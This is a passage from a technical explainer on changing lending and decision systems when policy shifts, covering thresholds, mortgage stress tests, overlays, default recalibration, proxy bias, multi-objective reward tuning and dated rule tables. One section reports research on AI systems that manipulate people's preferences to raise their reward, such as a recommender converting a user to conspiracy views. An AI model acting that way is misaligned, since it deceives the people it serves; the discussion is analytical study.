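The bank can accept everyone up to the 6% band, which is 800 people. If the board lowers its limit to 3%, the bank has to stop at the 4% band and turn away another 150 people.

A threshold worked out this way depends on who applies. If half of the safest applicants went to a competitor, accepting everyone up to 4% would produce a default rate of 3.1%, and the bank would have to refuse the 4% band as well, even though neither the board's limit nor the model had changed. A threshold based on m, L and w would not have moved, so the bank needs to record which method it used.

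Some statements of risk appetite are too far removed from individual decisions to be turned into a threshold. In a June 2025 discussion paper, the FCA gave examples of how it might define "tolerable harm" from looser mortgage rules. One was that arrears and repossessions should not grow by more than x% a year, with no value given for x. The FCA acknowledged that arrears also depend on the wider economy and that many such measures show harm only after a delay. A lender that adjusted its threshold to keep arrears steady would tend to loosen it in good years and tighten it in a recession, after the bad loans had already been made.

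Different people should control different parts of the calculation. Estimates of m and L are measurements, which the finance or credit risk team can update as evidence comes in. The weight or the limit expresses the board's preference, so only the board, or a committee with written authority from it, should change it. The two kinds of change are easy to confuse because both appear in the software as an edit to the same number. If the team re-estimates L at £6,600, for example, the threshold falls to 8.3% even though the board's risk appetite has not changed. The change record should therefore show the old and new values, which input moved, and who approved it. It is also sensible to keep approval away from anyone whose bonus depends on lending volume.

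UK regulators have recently given lenders more of these choices. The 15% limit on mortgages at high multiples of income used to apply to each larger lender separately. Under the final policy in the FCA's *The Financial Policy Committee's recommendation on loan to income ratios* (2026), a lender may exceed 15% as long as the market as a whole stays consistent with the limit. The regulators had proposed that lenders could set their own strategies given "appropriate internal governance and controls", according to Financial Reporter's *Regulators plan to further relax high LTI lending limits*. A lender could hard-code the old limit and check it against its own records, but it can't calculate the market's total. The Bank of England's supervisory arm will publish that figure each quarter, and somebody has to read it and decide whether to change the lender's own cap.

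### The UK mortgage stress test

The FCA requires lenders to stress test whether borrowers could still afford their loans if interest rates rose. The test must cover at least the first five years of the loan, or the whole contract if that is shorter. Loans with a rate fixed for five years or more are exempt. Lenders must consider market expectations of future rates. They may use their own models but not their own forecasts, and must be able to justify the result by reference to an independent forecast.

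The rule doesn't specify which interest rate to start from, and the common practice of adding a margin to the reversion rate can overstate the risk. Most lenders offer existing customers a new deal when the introductory one ends, so few of them need ever pay the reversion rate. The FCA set out this flexibility on a new web page on 7 March 2025 (Regulation Tomorrow, *FCA taking steps to improve access and flexibility for mortgage borrowers*, 2025), explaining that lenders that offer new deals may test against the rate they are likely to offer. It did not change the wording of the rule.

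Lenders then cut their stress rates one after another. Santander (2025) estimated that many customers could borrow £10,000 to £35,000 more than the day before. *Halifax, Bank of Scotland, BM Solutions and Lloyds Bank tweak stress tests* (Sagar, 2025) reported the next large change. Nationwide, Britain's biggest building society, followed a month later (Nationwide, 2025).

| Lender | Date in 2025 | Cut in stress rate | Extra borrowing |
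|---|---|---|---|
| Santander | 28 March | Up to 0.75 percentage points | £10,000 to £35,000 for many customers |
| Halifax, Lloyds Bank and sister brands | 15 April | Not disclosed | Up to 13% on a typical maximum loan |
| Nationwide | 15 May | 0.75 to 1.25 percentage points | £28,000 on average |

Nationwide and the Lloyds brands also lowered the rate they used for loans fixed for five years or more. The FCA's test does not apply to those loans, so the lenders had set that rate under their own policy and could have lowered it at any time.

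By August the average cut was 1.1 percentage points on loans fixed for five years or fewer, according to Sagar (2025), in *Almost two-thirds of brokers see improvement in affordability post-stress test changes*. To see what a cut of that size does, take a household that can afford £1,500 a month over 25 years. The largest loan it can support is

A = P × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r

where P is the monthly payment, r the monthly interest rate and n the number of payments, here 300. Lenders often tested at 8% to 9%, according to Which?'s *Is it about to become easier to get a mortgage?*. At 8.5% the household can borrow about £186,000. At 7.4% it can borrow about £205,000, or 10% more, on the same income.

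The household pays its actual rate, not the stress rate. If that rate is 4.5%, the monthly payment is about £1,140 on the larger loan and £1,035 on the smaller one. Taking the larger loan shrinks the gap between the payment and the £1,500 the household can afford from £465 to £360.

The extra £30,000 or so that market participants reported to the FCA fits this arithmetic, since 10% of a £300,000 loan is £30,000. The FCA said its own sales data for the third quarter of 2025 showed only an emerging shift, because many of the new loans had not yet completed.

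Brokers reported more uneven results. In the poll that Sagar reported, 26% had seen a big improvement in affordability for first-time buyers and 35% a small one, while 19% had seen no change and about as many had seen affordability get worse. Nicholas Mendes of the broker John Charcol estimated the gain in real cases at perhaps 3% to 5% of the maximum loan, mostly for people who had been narrowly failing the test.

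One reason for the difference is that lenders apply several limits at once and lend no more than the lowest. If Y is annual income and k is the lender's cap on the multiple of income it will lend, the maximum loan is the smaller of A and kY. In Nationwide's example of a first-time buyer earning £55,000, the new stress rate raised the maximum loan from £304,200 to £330,000, which is six times income and the most Nationwide would lend under the scheme. A further cut in the stress rate would not have increased it. In the example of a remortgage with no extra borrowing, which falls outside the national limit on high multiples, the maximum rose by £42,600 on an income of £45,000. The 40-year term in that example also helped, because a lower rate makes more difference over a longer loan. Nationwide complained that the national limit "dampens" the effect of the FCA's clarification. Anyone changing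 one setting in a system like this should first check how often that setting decides the outcome.

### Arrears, house prices and the 2026 consultation

UK Finance (2025), the trade body for banks and other lenders, tried to estimate how relaxing the old test would affect arrears. Interest rates rose sharply after 2022, so some borrowers were paying more than the rate their lender had tested them at. Of these, 1.75% were in arrears, compared with 0.21% of borrowers who were still paying less than their test rate. UK Finance applied the 1.75% to new lending and estimated that every 10,000 additional mortgages at a lower stress rate would lead to about 175 more loans in arrears.

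On that estimate, even 50,000 extra loans would add only 875 cases to the roughly 87,000 homeowner mortgages already in arrears. UK Finance concluded that lenders could responsibly accept a careful easing, though its members also stand to gain from one. The estimate may be too high because it assumes that the extra borrowers will do as badly as people who went through an exceptional rise in rates. Borrowers who ended up above their test rate may also have had other troubles, such as a poor credit record that kept them from getting a cheaper deal. The estimate may be too low because it counts only additional loans. Much of the effect of a lower stress rate is that people who would have got a mortgage anyway borrow more, which also raises their risk.

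The cushion also depends on where interest rates go next. Financial Reporter's *Lending at lower stress rates will result in higher arrears* (2025) said the market expected further cuts, though perhaps not until 2026. By October 2026, a headline on the same site put the average five-year fixed rate at 6%. At that rate, the household with the £205,000 loan would pay about £1,320 a month, and its margin would be half what it was at 4.5%. A stress rate that a lender chose while rates were falling may be too low once they have risen. The FCA allows a different approach in each case but expects the test not to be "mechanically linked to market expectations", so a lender has to have someone review the setting and can't just connect it to a feed of market rates.

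The objection about house prices is harder for any single lender to examine. If one bank lends its customers £30,000 more, they can outbid other buyers. But if most banks do so and builders put up no more houses, buyers bid against each other with the extra money, and some of the gain goes to sellers. UK Finance warned of this, and the FCA cited Institute for Fiscal Studies research which found that housing supply in UK neighbourhoods responds weakly to demand by international standards. A bank that tested its new stress rate on past applications would miss this effect, because house prices in those records reflect the old lending standards.

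The FCA decided in December 2025 that the stress test needed no further change. Its June 2026 consultation covers other parts of the mortgage rules, and it planned to publish final rules in the second half of the year. Under one proposal, a borrower would no longer need a credible plan for repaying the interest-only part of a mortgage if that part was less than 25% of the property's value. In its cost analysis, the FCA did not quantify the increase in arrears and classed any effect on house prices as "second order / uncertain". It cited research that values the harm to wellbeing of a household in arrears, on all kinds of debt and bills combined, at over £12,000 a year. If that figure applied to UK Finance's 175 cases, the annual cost would be about £2.1 million for every 10,000 extra loans. The FCA put no value on the benefit to people who would get a home sooner.

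The analysis also covers little of the work of changing software. The FCA estimated that lenders would spend £410,000 reading and interpreting the proposals, but it gave no figure for altering their systems because the proposed changes are optional. UK Finance (2026) welcomed this flexibility but asked for clear guidance so that lenders could use it without repeating past problems with interest-only loans.

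### Hard rules after the score

A bank can also place a hard rule after the model to refuse certain applicants whatever their score. Hard rules suit legal requirements because the bank can show an auditor exactly what the software does. They are also quick to write, so banks have accumulated many of them.

The FCA's definition of a "credit-impaired customer" began as a reporting category but has since gained other uses. It covers anyone who has been three months or more in arrears on a loan in the last two years. It also covers anyone who, in the last three years, had a court judgment for a debt over £500, or was subject to a bankruptcy order or a formal arrangement with creditors. According to the FCA, regulators later gave the definition a role in the rules on debt consolidation, partly to stop people from manipulating applications to avoid stricter checks. Some lenders now appear to apply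 it to ordinary mortgages, including for people whose finances have recovered.

The FCA describes an applicant who had left an abusive partner two years earlier and had a stable job, a good recent payment record and enough income for the loan. The lender's system automatically declined the application because of debts from the time of the abuse, but after a broker contacted the lender, it assessed the case by hand and offered a mortgage on affordable terms. People without such a broker may go to a specialist lender and pay more. In 2025 the median rate on credit-impaired mortgages was 6.44%, against 4.33% on others. On £200,000 over 25 years, the higher rate adds about £250 a month, although some of that reflects real risk.

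The FCA's own research found that credit-impaired first-time buyers fall into arrears more often, even when other features of the loan are the same. A lender could cite this finding to defend the rule. It is a good reason to include credit history in a model, but it doesn't justify refusing everyone in the category, because a model that includes credit history will already give most of the riskier applicants a worse score. The rule then changes the outcome mainly for applicants whose scores are good enough to be accepted. The FCA proposes to state explicitly where its definition applies, and it would leave lenders free to set their own appetite for risk. A lender that wanted to keep the refusal would have to justify it with evidence about its own customers.

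### How overlays work and how they fail

An overlay changes the model's estimate. Suppose a bank's model learned from data that ended before a wave of job losses in hospitality. The bank might multiply the default probability of hospitality workers by 1.3 until it has newer data. With a threshold of 10%, the bank would then refuse a worker whose original estimate was 8%, because the adjusted estimate is 10.4%.

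Lowering the threshold for hospitality workers to 7.7% would produce the same decisions, but the two methods mean different things. An overlay is appropriate when the bank thinks the model has the risk wrong, and a lower threshold when the bank has become less willing to take the risk. The choice has consequences because banks also use the estimated probability for other purposes, such as setting the interest rate and putting money aside for losses. If a manager inflates p just to be cautious, those calculations will be wrong as well. (If the model also feeds the bank's capital requirements, a regulator may have a say.)

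Overlays accumulate over time. For example, three committees might each raise the default probability by 20% over two years, one for inflation, one for rising rents and one for a weakness in the data. Together, these overlays would multiply it by 1.73. If the board also lowered the threshold to 6.9% during that time, the bank would be refusing everyone whose original score was above 4%. Each decision may have been reasonable, but nobody chose 4% as the cutoff, and the committees may all have been responding to the same pressure on household budgets.

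They can also conflict, or give different results when the bank applies them in a different order. If an applicant is at 6.5%, and one overlay adds 2 percentage points while another multiplies by 1.2, adding first gives 10.2%, a refusal at the 10% threshold, but multiplying first gives 9.8%, an approval. Hard rules have the same problem when one approves all existing customers and another declines anyone with a recent court judgment. The bank needs to write down the order in which it applies adjustments and test cases that fall under more than one.

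Many overlays outlast the reason for them because they stay in place until someone decides to remove them. The employee who removes one may be blamed if losses then rise, whereas nobody is likely to trace a lost customer back to an overlay that stayed. The margins that UK lenders kept in their stress tests were an example by 2025, when interest rates were coming down.

The most serious limitation is that these methods cannot repair a model that predicts the wrong thing. With a threshold, the bank approves everyone whose risk score is below t. Moving t makes that group larger or smaller, but it can never admit an applicant with a higher score while excluding one with a lower score. In the earlier example, a new law bans loans that people could repay only by going without essentials. An applicant with a 5% chance of default might repay comfortably, while another with a 3% chance might repay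 by skipping meals. The bank should now accept the first and refuse the second, but no value of t will do that. An overlay could reverse their order only if it used further information, such as each household's essential spending. The bank would then be building a second model by hand, without the testing it would give a proper one, so retraining is likely to be the better course.

### An owner and an expiry date

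Every overlay should have one named owner and a date on which it ends unless somebody renews it. An entry in the bank's register might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Adjustment | Multiply default probability by 1.3 for hospitality workers |
| Reason | Job losses since the model's training data ended |
| Owner | Head of personal loan risk |
| In force | 1 February to 31 July |
| Effect last month | 42 applications refused that the model alone would have approved |
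| Remove early if | Defaults among hospitality workers match the original scores for three months |
| If nobody acts by the expiry date | Refer affected applications to an underwriter |

The entry for last month's effect comes from running each application twice, with and without the overlay. If the number is zero, the owner can delete the overlay. If it is large, the owner should be able to defend the overlay to the people who set the bank's risk appetite. The bank won't learn whether the 42 would have repaid, so it may want to approve a small random sample of such cases, at some cost, to find out.

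The last row matters because automatic expiry is not always safe. If an overlay that restricts risky lending expired automatically, the bank would loosen its standards without anyone having decided to. A hard rule that implements a statute should have no expiry date, since the obligation continues until the law changes. It needs a link to its row in the traceability table so that staff review it when that happens.

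An owner who renews the same overlay for the third time should have to explain why the bank has not corrected the model.

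## Retraining a model to a new target or reward

A bank that keeps renewing the same overlay may have a model that estimates the wrong thing. The bank has to change the model itself if a regulator redefines the outcome the model predicts, or if a law forbids one of the inputs. Agents that learn by trial and error also need retraining when the organisation changes the balance between their goals. Retraining is slower than moving a threshold because it needs data that reflect the new standard.

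### A new definition of default

European rules define default for the models that banks use to calculate how much capital they need. A retail borrower is in default, for example, once more than €100 and more than 1% of the debt has been overdue for over 90 consecutive days. Regulators sometimes adjust the definition. In July 2026 the European Banking Authority published the official translations of its latest amendments, which change how banks count overdue invoices they have bought from businesses. The Authority kept the 1% limit on how much value a debt can lose in a restructuring before the borrower counts as in default, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA publishes official translation of amended guidelines* (2026).

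Suppose a new definition raises the number of defaults among 10,000 past loans from 300 to 360. A model built on the old definition predicts 3% on average, and the bank now needs 3.6%. The quick correction works on the odds of default, p/(1 − p), or rather on their logarithm:

ln(0.036/0.964) − ln(0.03/0.97) ≈ 0.19

The bank adds 0.19 to every applicant's log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.21. An applicant with a 2% chance of default moves to 2.4%, and one at 9% moves to 10.7%. Multiplying the probabilities by 1.2 would give similar answers for safe borrowers, but it would turn a 90% chance of default into 108%. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, says the log-odds method is popular in credit risk because it avoids this problem.

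The formula is exact only if defaulters and non-defaulters each keep the same mix of characteristics as before and only the proportion of each group changes. A new definition instead moves 60 of the same 10,000 people from one group to the other, so the corrected average can miss its target. If the old model put 8,000 borrowers at 1%, 1,500 at 6% and 500 at 26%, adding 0.19 would give 353 predicted defaults, and the bank would need to add about 0.21 to reach 360. The bank can easily correct this by trying slightly larger values.

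The individual estimates are harder to check. Tasche compared eight correction methods on an invented rating scale with 17 grades, where the default rate rose from 1% to 5% and the mix of borrowers also changed. The log-odds formula overshot to 6%, while the other seven methods gave 5% or very close to it. But those seven still distributed the risk differently among borrowers. Tasche averaged the square roots of the corrected probabilities to approximate the curved formulas that turn default probabilities into capital requirements, and the results ranged from 0.132 to 0.192. A bank could match the new default rate with any of these seven methods and report quite different capital needs depending on which it chose.

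Tasche suggests also matching a second quantity, the AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. The AUC was 0.80 before the correction. Simple scaling, capped at 100%, implied an AUC of 0.95, much higher than anyone had observed for the model. Matching the AUC is a sensible safeguard when the economy changes the default rate, which is the case Tasche studied. It is less convincing when a regulator changes the definition of default, since the model may be worse at predicting the new outcome than the old one.

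All the methods also keep borrowers in the same order of risk. Suppose that 600 of the 10,000 loans had been restructured, the old model gave every borrower a 3% risk of default, and all 60 new defaults are among those 600. Their true rate is now 78 in 600, or 13%, while the other 9,400 borrowers are still at 3%. The quick correction puts everybody at 3.6%. This matches the total number of defaults, but it slightly overstates the risk of most borrowers and badly understates the risk of those with restructured loans, the group the regulator had in mind. To check for this, the bank can relabel a sample of loans under the new definition and compare predicted and actual defaults in each group that the definition is likely to affect.

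### Relabelling and refitting

For the full remedy, staff relabel each old loan as if the new definition had been in force at the time. They then refit the model to these labels and test it on loans they held back. Unlike the quick correction, refitting can change how the model ranks borrowers, because the refitted model can take restructuring into account. If the bank uses the model to calculate its capital requirements, it may also need a regulator's approval for the refit.

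Old records often lack the data needed to apply the new definition. To apply the European rule, a bank must know how much was overdue on each day, including fees and interest, and how much the borrower owed in total. An archive that stored only the number of missed payments at each month's end can't show whether someone was €90 or €110 behind on day 91. The bank can estimate the missing labels, but the refitted model will then partly learn the bank's guesses. It can leave out uncertain loans, but that would remove borrowers near the threshold, whose labels are most likely to change. Or it can wait for new outcomes, which for a model that predicts default within 12 months would take a year of new lending and another year to see how the last of those loans turned out.

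The bank can reasonably use the quick correction at once, refit the model on reconstructed labels when they are ready, and check the result against real outcomes as they arrive. It should keep both labels for every loan so that it can tell whether a rise in defaults came from a change in its borrowers or in the definition.

The lending threshold may need to change too. In the earlier example, a repaid loan earned £600, a default cost £5,400 and the threshold was 10%. Suppose the 60 extra defaulters eventually paid and cost the bank nothing. The same total loss is now spread over 360 defaults instead of 300, so the average loss per default falls to £4,500 and the threshold rises to 600/5,100, or 11.8%. If the bank corrected its probabilities but kept the 10% threshold, it would start refusing the applicant whose probability of default moved from 9% to 10.7%, although neither the money at stake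 nor the board's appetite for risk had changed.

### Why deleting a forbidden input is not enough

A law may also forbid a lender to use some fact about an applicant. If the model relied on that fact, deleting it leaves a gap in the formula, so engineers normally refit the model to the remaining inputs. The refitted model tends to recover part of the forbidden information from those inputs.

Take two groups of equal size, in which 10% of group A and 5% of group B default. Four-fifths of group A live in the north of a city and four-fifths of group B in the south. Where someone lives has no effect of its own on repayment. Once the bank removes group membership and refits, the model finds that 9% of borrowers in the north default (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 5%) and 6% in the south. It then gives members of group A an average estimate of 8.4% and members of group B 6.6%. The gap between the groups has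 shrunk from 5 percentage points to 1.8, but the model has started to charge people for their address. In general, with X for the permitted inputs and G for the forbidden one,

P(default | X) = Σ P(default | X, G = g) × P(G = g | X)

where the sum runs over the groups g. The better X predicts G, the more of the old gap returns. Other inputs such as occupation, first language or type of phone would bring the two averages closer to 10% and 5%.

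Removing the address as well only shifts weight to the next-best predictors of group membership, many of which also carry legitimate information about repayment. Another approach is to keep G while fitting the model, so that the address does not absorb its effect, and then average over the groups when making decisions. Everyone in the example would then get 7.5%. The bank knowingly gives up some accuracy, because group A does actually default more often. It also needs to hold the forbidden data for training, which the same law may not allow. Developers can instead add a penalty for gaps between groups to the loss function, although whether that is lawful in lending is a separate question.

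How far a lender must go depends on the wording of the obligation. The EU's new consumer credit rules bar lenders from using social networks as a data source, so a lender that drops this data and refits its model has probably complied, even if other data reveal something similar. A ban on disadvantaging a group is more demanding, because the lender has to look at the model's outcomes.

Someone also has to notice the proxy. In *HADA*, Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta (2025) put a bank's credit-scoring model behind a set of language-model agents, so that a manager, auditor, ethics lead or customer could question the model and ask for changes in ordinary language. In one of five scripted scenarios in a test environment, they used the system to detect and correct a bias linked to ZIP codes. They judged success by watching the walkthroughs and reading the logs, and reported that the design met all six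 of their objectives. This is evidence that an ethics lead's complaint can reach the model, but weaker evidence that the system would find a proxy nobody had written into the script.

### Changing the reward of a debt-collection agent

During training, a reinforcement learning agent comes to favour the actions that earn high scores from its reward function. Imagine one that decides how to contact customers who have fallen behind. For every 100 accounts, tactic A (frequent phone calls) recovers £50,000 and causes eight complaints. Tactic B (letters) recovers £40,000 and causes two. The reward, in thousands of pounds, is

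reward = money recovered − w × complaints

With w = 1, A scores higher, 42 to 38. If the company takes complaints more seriously and sets w = 2, B scores higher, 36 to 34. B becomes the preferred tactic when w passes 10/6, or about 1.67.

Editing the weight w in the code does not by itself change anything for customers. The developers used the reward function to train the agent, but the deployed software contains only the learned strategy, which maps each customer's situation to an action. The agent will keep phoning customers as before until someone retrains it. An auditor who reads the reward function will see the new weight and could wrongly report that the agent's behavior has changed. Some agents calculate rewards afresh to plan each action, and for those the edit would take effect at once.

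Retraining from old logs also requires care. *LEMUR* (2026), a method for training agents on several people's preferences, recalculates the reward of every stored experience each time the reward model changes, because the old figures would otherwise mislead the agent. The debt-collection company can do the same if its logs record both parts of the reward, such as £50,000 and eight complaints, but not if they record only the combined figure, such as 42. Even good logs mostly describe what the old agent did, so they may contain little about gentler tactics, and testing those would mean experimenting on people in debt.

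### Reusing separate estimates for each goal

Developers can make later changes cheaper by having the agent estimate each goal separately. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard method. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of taking action a in situation s and following strategy π afterwards is

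Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

Here ψ is a list of expected totals, one for each feature, and w is the list of weights. For tactic A, ψ is (50, 8), and the weights change from (1, −1) to (1, −2). The company can rescore every action by multiplying its ψ by the new weights, without collecting new data.

The agent then takes whichever action has the highest new score under any of its stored strategies. Barreto and colleagues proved that, under the new weights, the result falls short of the best stored strategy by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). Here ε is the largest error in the estimates, and γ, a number below 1, sets how much the future counts. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 allows a shortfall of 20, so the guarantee can be too loose to be useful. It also holds only if the world responds to the agent as before. If a recession makes phone calls less effective, the stored totals are out of date whatever the weights.

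The guarantee compares the new behaviour with the old strategies and not with the best possible one. Suppose the agent can also begin by offering a payment holiday and follow it with either phone calls or a letter:

| Tactic | Recovered (£000) | Complaints | Reward at w = 1 | Reward at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: phone calls | 50 | 8 | 42 | 34 |
| B: letters | 40 | 2 | 38 | 36 |
| Payment holiday, then phone calls | 44 | 5 | 39 | 34 |
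| Payment holiday, then a letter | 38 | 0 | 38 | 38 |

At w = 1, an agent that has granted a holiday scores higher by following it with phone calls, 39 to 38. Its stored estimate for offering a holiday therefore includes the calls and their five complaints. When the company changes w to 2, that estimate falls to 34, so the agent picks B, which scores 36. This improves on the old strategy, as the theorem guarantees, but a holiday followed by a letter would score 38. The agent misses that option because its estimate assumes it will continue with the old strategy, which the company wants to change.

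Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, showed how to close this gap. They proved that an agent can find the best behaviour for any linear weighting, with no further training, if its stored strategies include a best one for every possible set of weights. Their algorithm picks the weightings to train on until the collection is complete, and they also give a bound on the loss when it is incomplete. In the example, two strategies are enough, because Tactic A is best when w is below 1.5 and the holiday followed by a letter is best above that. A company that had trained a second agent at w = 3 would already have had the second strategy.

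This protection covers only goals that the developers listed at the start. If a new rule requires the company to protect customers with mental health problems, and the agent has no estimate of harm to them, the developers cannot give that harm more weight.

### Agents that take the weights as an input

Developers can train one agent that receives the weights along with the customer's details, instead of storing several strategies. They draw a new set of weights for each training episode, so the agent trains on many different sets. After deployment, when the company changes the weights, the agent's behaviour should change immediately.

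In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents did better on a goal when it had a higher weight. They used Tetris, Snake and a multiplayer battle game. For each game and method, they trained 30 agents from different random starting points and selected the best runs. They then ran the selected agents through batches of games under 30 evenly spaced sets of weights and calculated the rank correlation between the weight on a goal and the result on it. A correlation of 1 means that a higher weight always went with a better result, 0 that there was no relationship and −1 that a higher weight always went with a worse result.

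| Game | Rank correlation for each of three goals |
|---|---|
| Tetris | 0.87, 0.73, 0.70 |
| Battle game | 0.74, 0.52, 0.06 |
| Snake | 0.96, −0.16, −0.66 |

In Tetris, all three controls worked. In the battle game, the weight on towers did almost nothing. In Snake, raising the weight on the "corpse" goal made the agent achieve less of it, and de las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect the design of that reward is the cause. The usual performance measures did not reveal these faults. On one of these measures, which favours a wide range of good results, an ordinary agent that ignored the weights scored 1.33 in the battle game, while the adjustable agent scored 0.37. A company that relied on such a measure could therefore choose an agent whose behaviour it can't adjust.

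The researchers also changed the weights halfway through a game of Tetris, from rewarding fast drops and combinations to rewarding only rotation. After a short delay, the agent rotated pieces much more often. This is a single example, and games are very different from debt collection, but a company can easily adapt the test. Before relying on an adjustable agent, it can vary each weight across its range in simulation and check that the right outcome changes in the right direction. The company has to depend on such tests because this approach has no theorem like the one for stored strategies.

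A claim that an agent has practised on all weightings also needs checking. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a training shortcut that replaces the weights developers requested with weights matching what the agent achieved. If a simulated hopping robot keeps falling over within a few dozen steps, each attempt ends in much the same trade-off, and the training data cluster around it. The agent may then have practised on only a small part of the range the developers requested.

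Some engineers let a second model set the weights on the first model's objectives. In *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the base agent is frozen after training and a separate network adjusts these weights as the robot walks, with a penalty for abrupt changes. This suits a robot that might drop its load but would suit a lender badly, because the lender's board should set the weights and a legal change has to take full effect on its date instead of phasing in.

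### Replacing a weight with a limit

Policies often set a limit instead of a weight. Suppose the company will accept no more than two complaints per 100 accounts. Tactic B meets that limit and recovers more than the payment holiday with a letter, but no value of w makes it the top choice, because B beats the holiday only when w is below 1 and beats A only when w is above 1.67. Weighted sums can miss reasonable compromises like B, as de las Heras Molins and colleagues acknowledge.

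Constrained training states the limit directly. The agent looks for the strategy π that maximises the money recovered, R(π), while keeping complaints, C(π), at or below a limit d. Developers usually turn this into a single expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The agent learns to increase L, while the training program raises λ when complaints are above d and lowers it when they are below. λ has the same role as w, but training finds its value, so nobody has to guess it. With d = 2, λ settles at 1.5, where phone calls and the holiday with a letter score equally well. The agent can then use phone calls for a quarter of accounts and the holiday with a letter for the rest, which recovers £41,000 with two complaints on average. That is £1,000 more than B recovers.

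Many boards would find the limit d easier to set than the weight w, because they can compare d with the complaints they receive. If a board changes d, the developers must retrain the agent, though they can start from the existing one. They can avoid retraining for each change by giving the agent d as an input and training it under many limits, but they then need to test this control as they would a weight.

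After constrained training, the agent keeps complaints within the limit on average across all accounts, provided that training has settled and live customers behave like those in training. In practice, λ can overshoot and the agent may swing between tactics, so the developers have to test the finished version. A limit on the average also doesn't protect any particular person. In the example, one customer in four gets the phone calls, perhaps by chance, and the company might struggle to explain that to a customer whose neighbour has the same debt but got a payment holiday. If the law bans a practice outright, a hard rule that removes the action from the agent's choices is safer.

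### Systems that influence their own target

A debt-collection agent can affect how people judge it. It could reduce complaints by treating customers better or by making them think complaining is pointless. Retraining it with a heavier weight on complaints would increase the reward for both approaches.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analysed the case where people's preferences change. In their example, a recommendation system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob, who doesn't want them. The first exposure scores −100 by his present preferences, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and every later one scores +100. A system that scores each step by what Bob wants at that moment has gained more than it lost by the third step, so its highest-scoring strategy is to convert him.

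Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences avoids that result but creates another problem. If the developers happen to measure his preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist, the best strategy is to keep him one, even if he starts to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They point out that regular retraining may not help, because Bob will say he is happy as he is when he is asked again. Similarly, bank reviewers who have worked beside a model for years may come to see its decisions as normal, and a model retrained on their labels could then keep the old model's standard with their apparent approval.

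Planning over a shorter period removes some of the incentive to influence people, since converting Bob isn't worthwhile within one step, but it makes other kinds of influence worse. Clickbait, for example, raises a user's interest today and damages trust later, and only a system that plans further ahead will take that damage into account. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing which preferences to satisfy and found flaws in all of them. The most cautious accepts a strategy only if every version of the person would prefer it to no action, which in Bob's case rules out everything except doing nothing.

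These are small mathematical models, which show what an ideal optimiser would do, not how often real systems do it. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers could describe a system that helps someone towards a view they are later glad to hold. The mathematics alone therefore can't distinguish education from manipulation, which limits any technical fix. Großmann, who calls the general problem "performative target shift", suggests that widespread use of AI could gradually make people more willing to let it act on its own.

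*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes capping a system's influence on people's preferences instead of banning it. Developers would estimate how a person's preferences would have developed under a baseline system, measure how far the actual system has moved them from that path, and limit both the total distance and the largest single step. Someone still has to choose the baseline, the measure and the two limits, and a cap would restrict helpful influence as much as harmful influence.

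A bank can use the idea of a baseline without the mathematics. It can have reviewers label some cases without seeing the model's recommendation, and ask a sample of customers about their treatment instead of waiting for complaints. If the blind reviewers disagree with the model much more often than reviewers who see its recommendations, the usual labels are a poor basis for retraining.

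## Supplying the current policy when the decision is made

Engineers can avoid retraining a model every time the law changes by keeping the standard in a separate text or table that the software consults for each case. They can then update the standard by editing a few lines. The remaining difficulty is getting the software to find the version in force and follow it.

### Law as a target that others keep up to date

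Kolt and colleagues make an ambitious case for designing AI systems to follow the law. Companies mostly write the standards that their systems follow, and the public has little say in them. In a democracy, legislatures and courts already make rules by procedures that people broadly accept, and revise them as conditions change. If developers built their systems to follow the law, the standards would update "automatically" as those institutions amended, repealed and reinterpreted statutes, and no company would have to decide for itself that society's standards had moved. They present legal compliance as a minimum, since plenty of harmful conduct is lawful.

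A system designed to follow the law does not update automatically when the law changes. When Australia's amendment took effect on 8 April 2022, the benefits software carried on as before. Kolt and colleagues describe making AI systems take in frequent and possibly substantial legal changes as a further challenge, and add that the legal materials and the tests also need regular updating. They note that changing a model's initial training data can cost far more than changing its system prompt or its input and output filters, which favours supplying the law at the time of the decision.

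### Rules with dates attached

Governments have experimented for years with "rules as code", which means writing legal rules as programs that a computer can run. For a rule that turns on a number, a small table does most of the work. Suppose a housing benefit has a limit on savings:

| Savings limit | From | To | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| £16,000 | 1 April 2024 | 31 March 2026 | 2024 Regulations, reg. 5 |
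| £18,000 | 1 April 2026 | 31 March 2027 | 2026 Regulations, reg. 2 |

The software picks the row that covers the date of the claim. A person with £17,000 in savings has too much to qualify if they claim on 20 March 2026, but qualifies if they claim on 5 April. If they claim in March and appeal in June, the software can still apply the March limit because the old row is still there.

OpenFisca, an open-source system for modelling taxes and benefits, works in much this way. Its documentation uses an invented flat tax on salaries, with rates of 20% from the start of 2015, 25% from 2016 and 30% from 2017, each linked to its legal source. A request for April 2016 returns 25%. To change the rate, someone adds a value and a start date without changing the formula. If the law changes the method of calculation, a programmer adds a second formula with its own start date. An abolished tax gets an end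 date. According to Interoperable Europe, economists can also run the system on survey data to estimate what a reform would cost and who would gain. GETTSIM's *GEP 3 — Parameters of the taxes and transfers system* describes a German model with similarly dated values.

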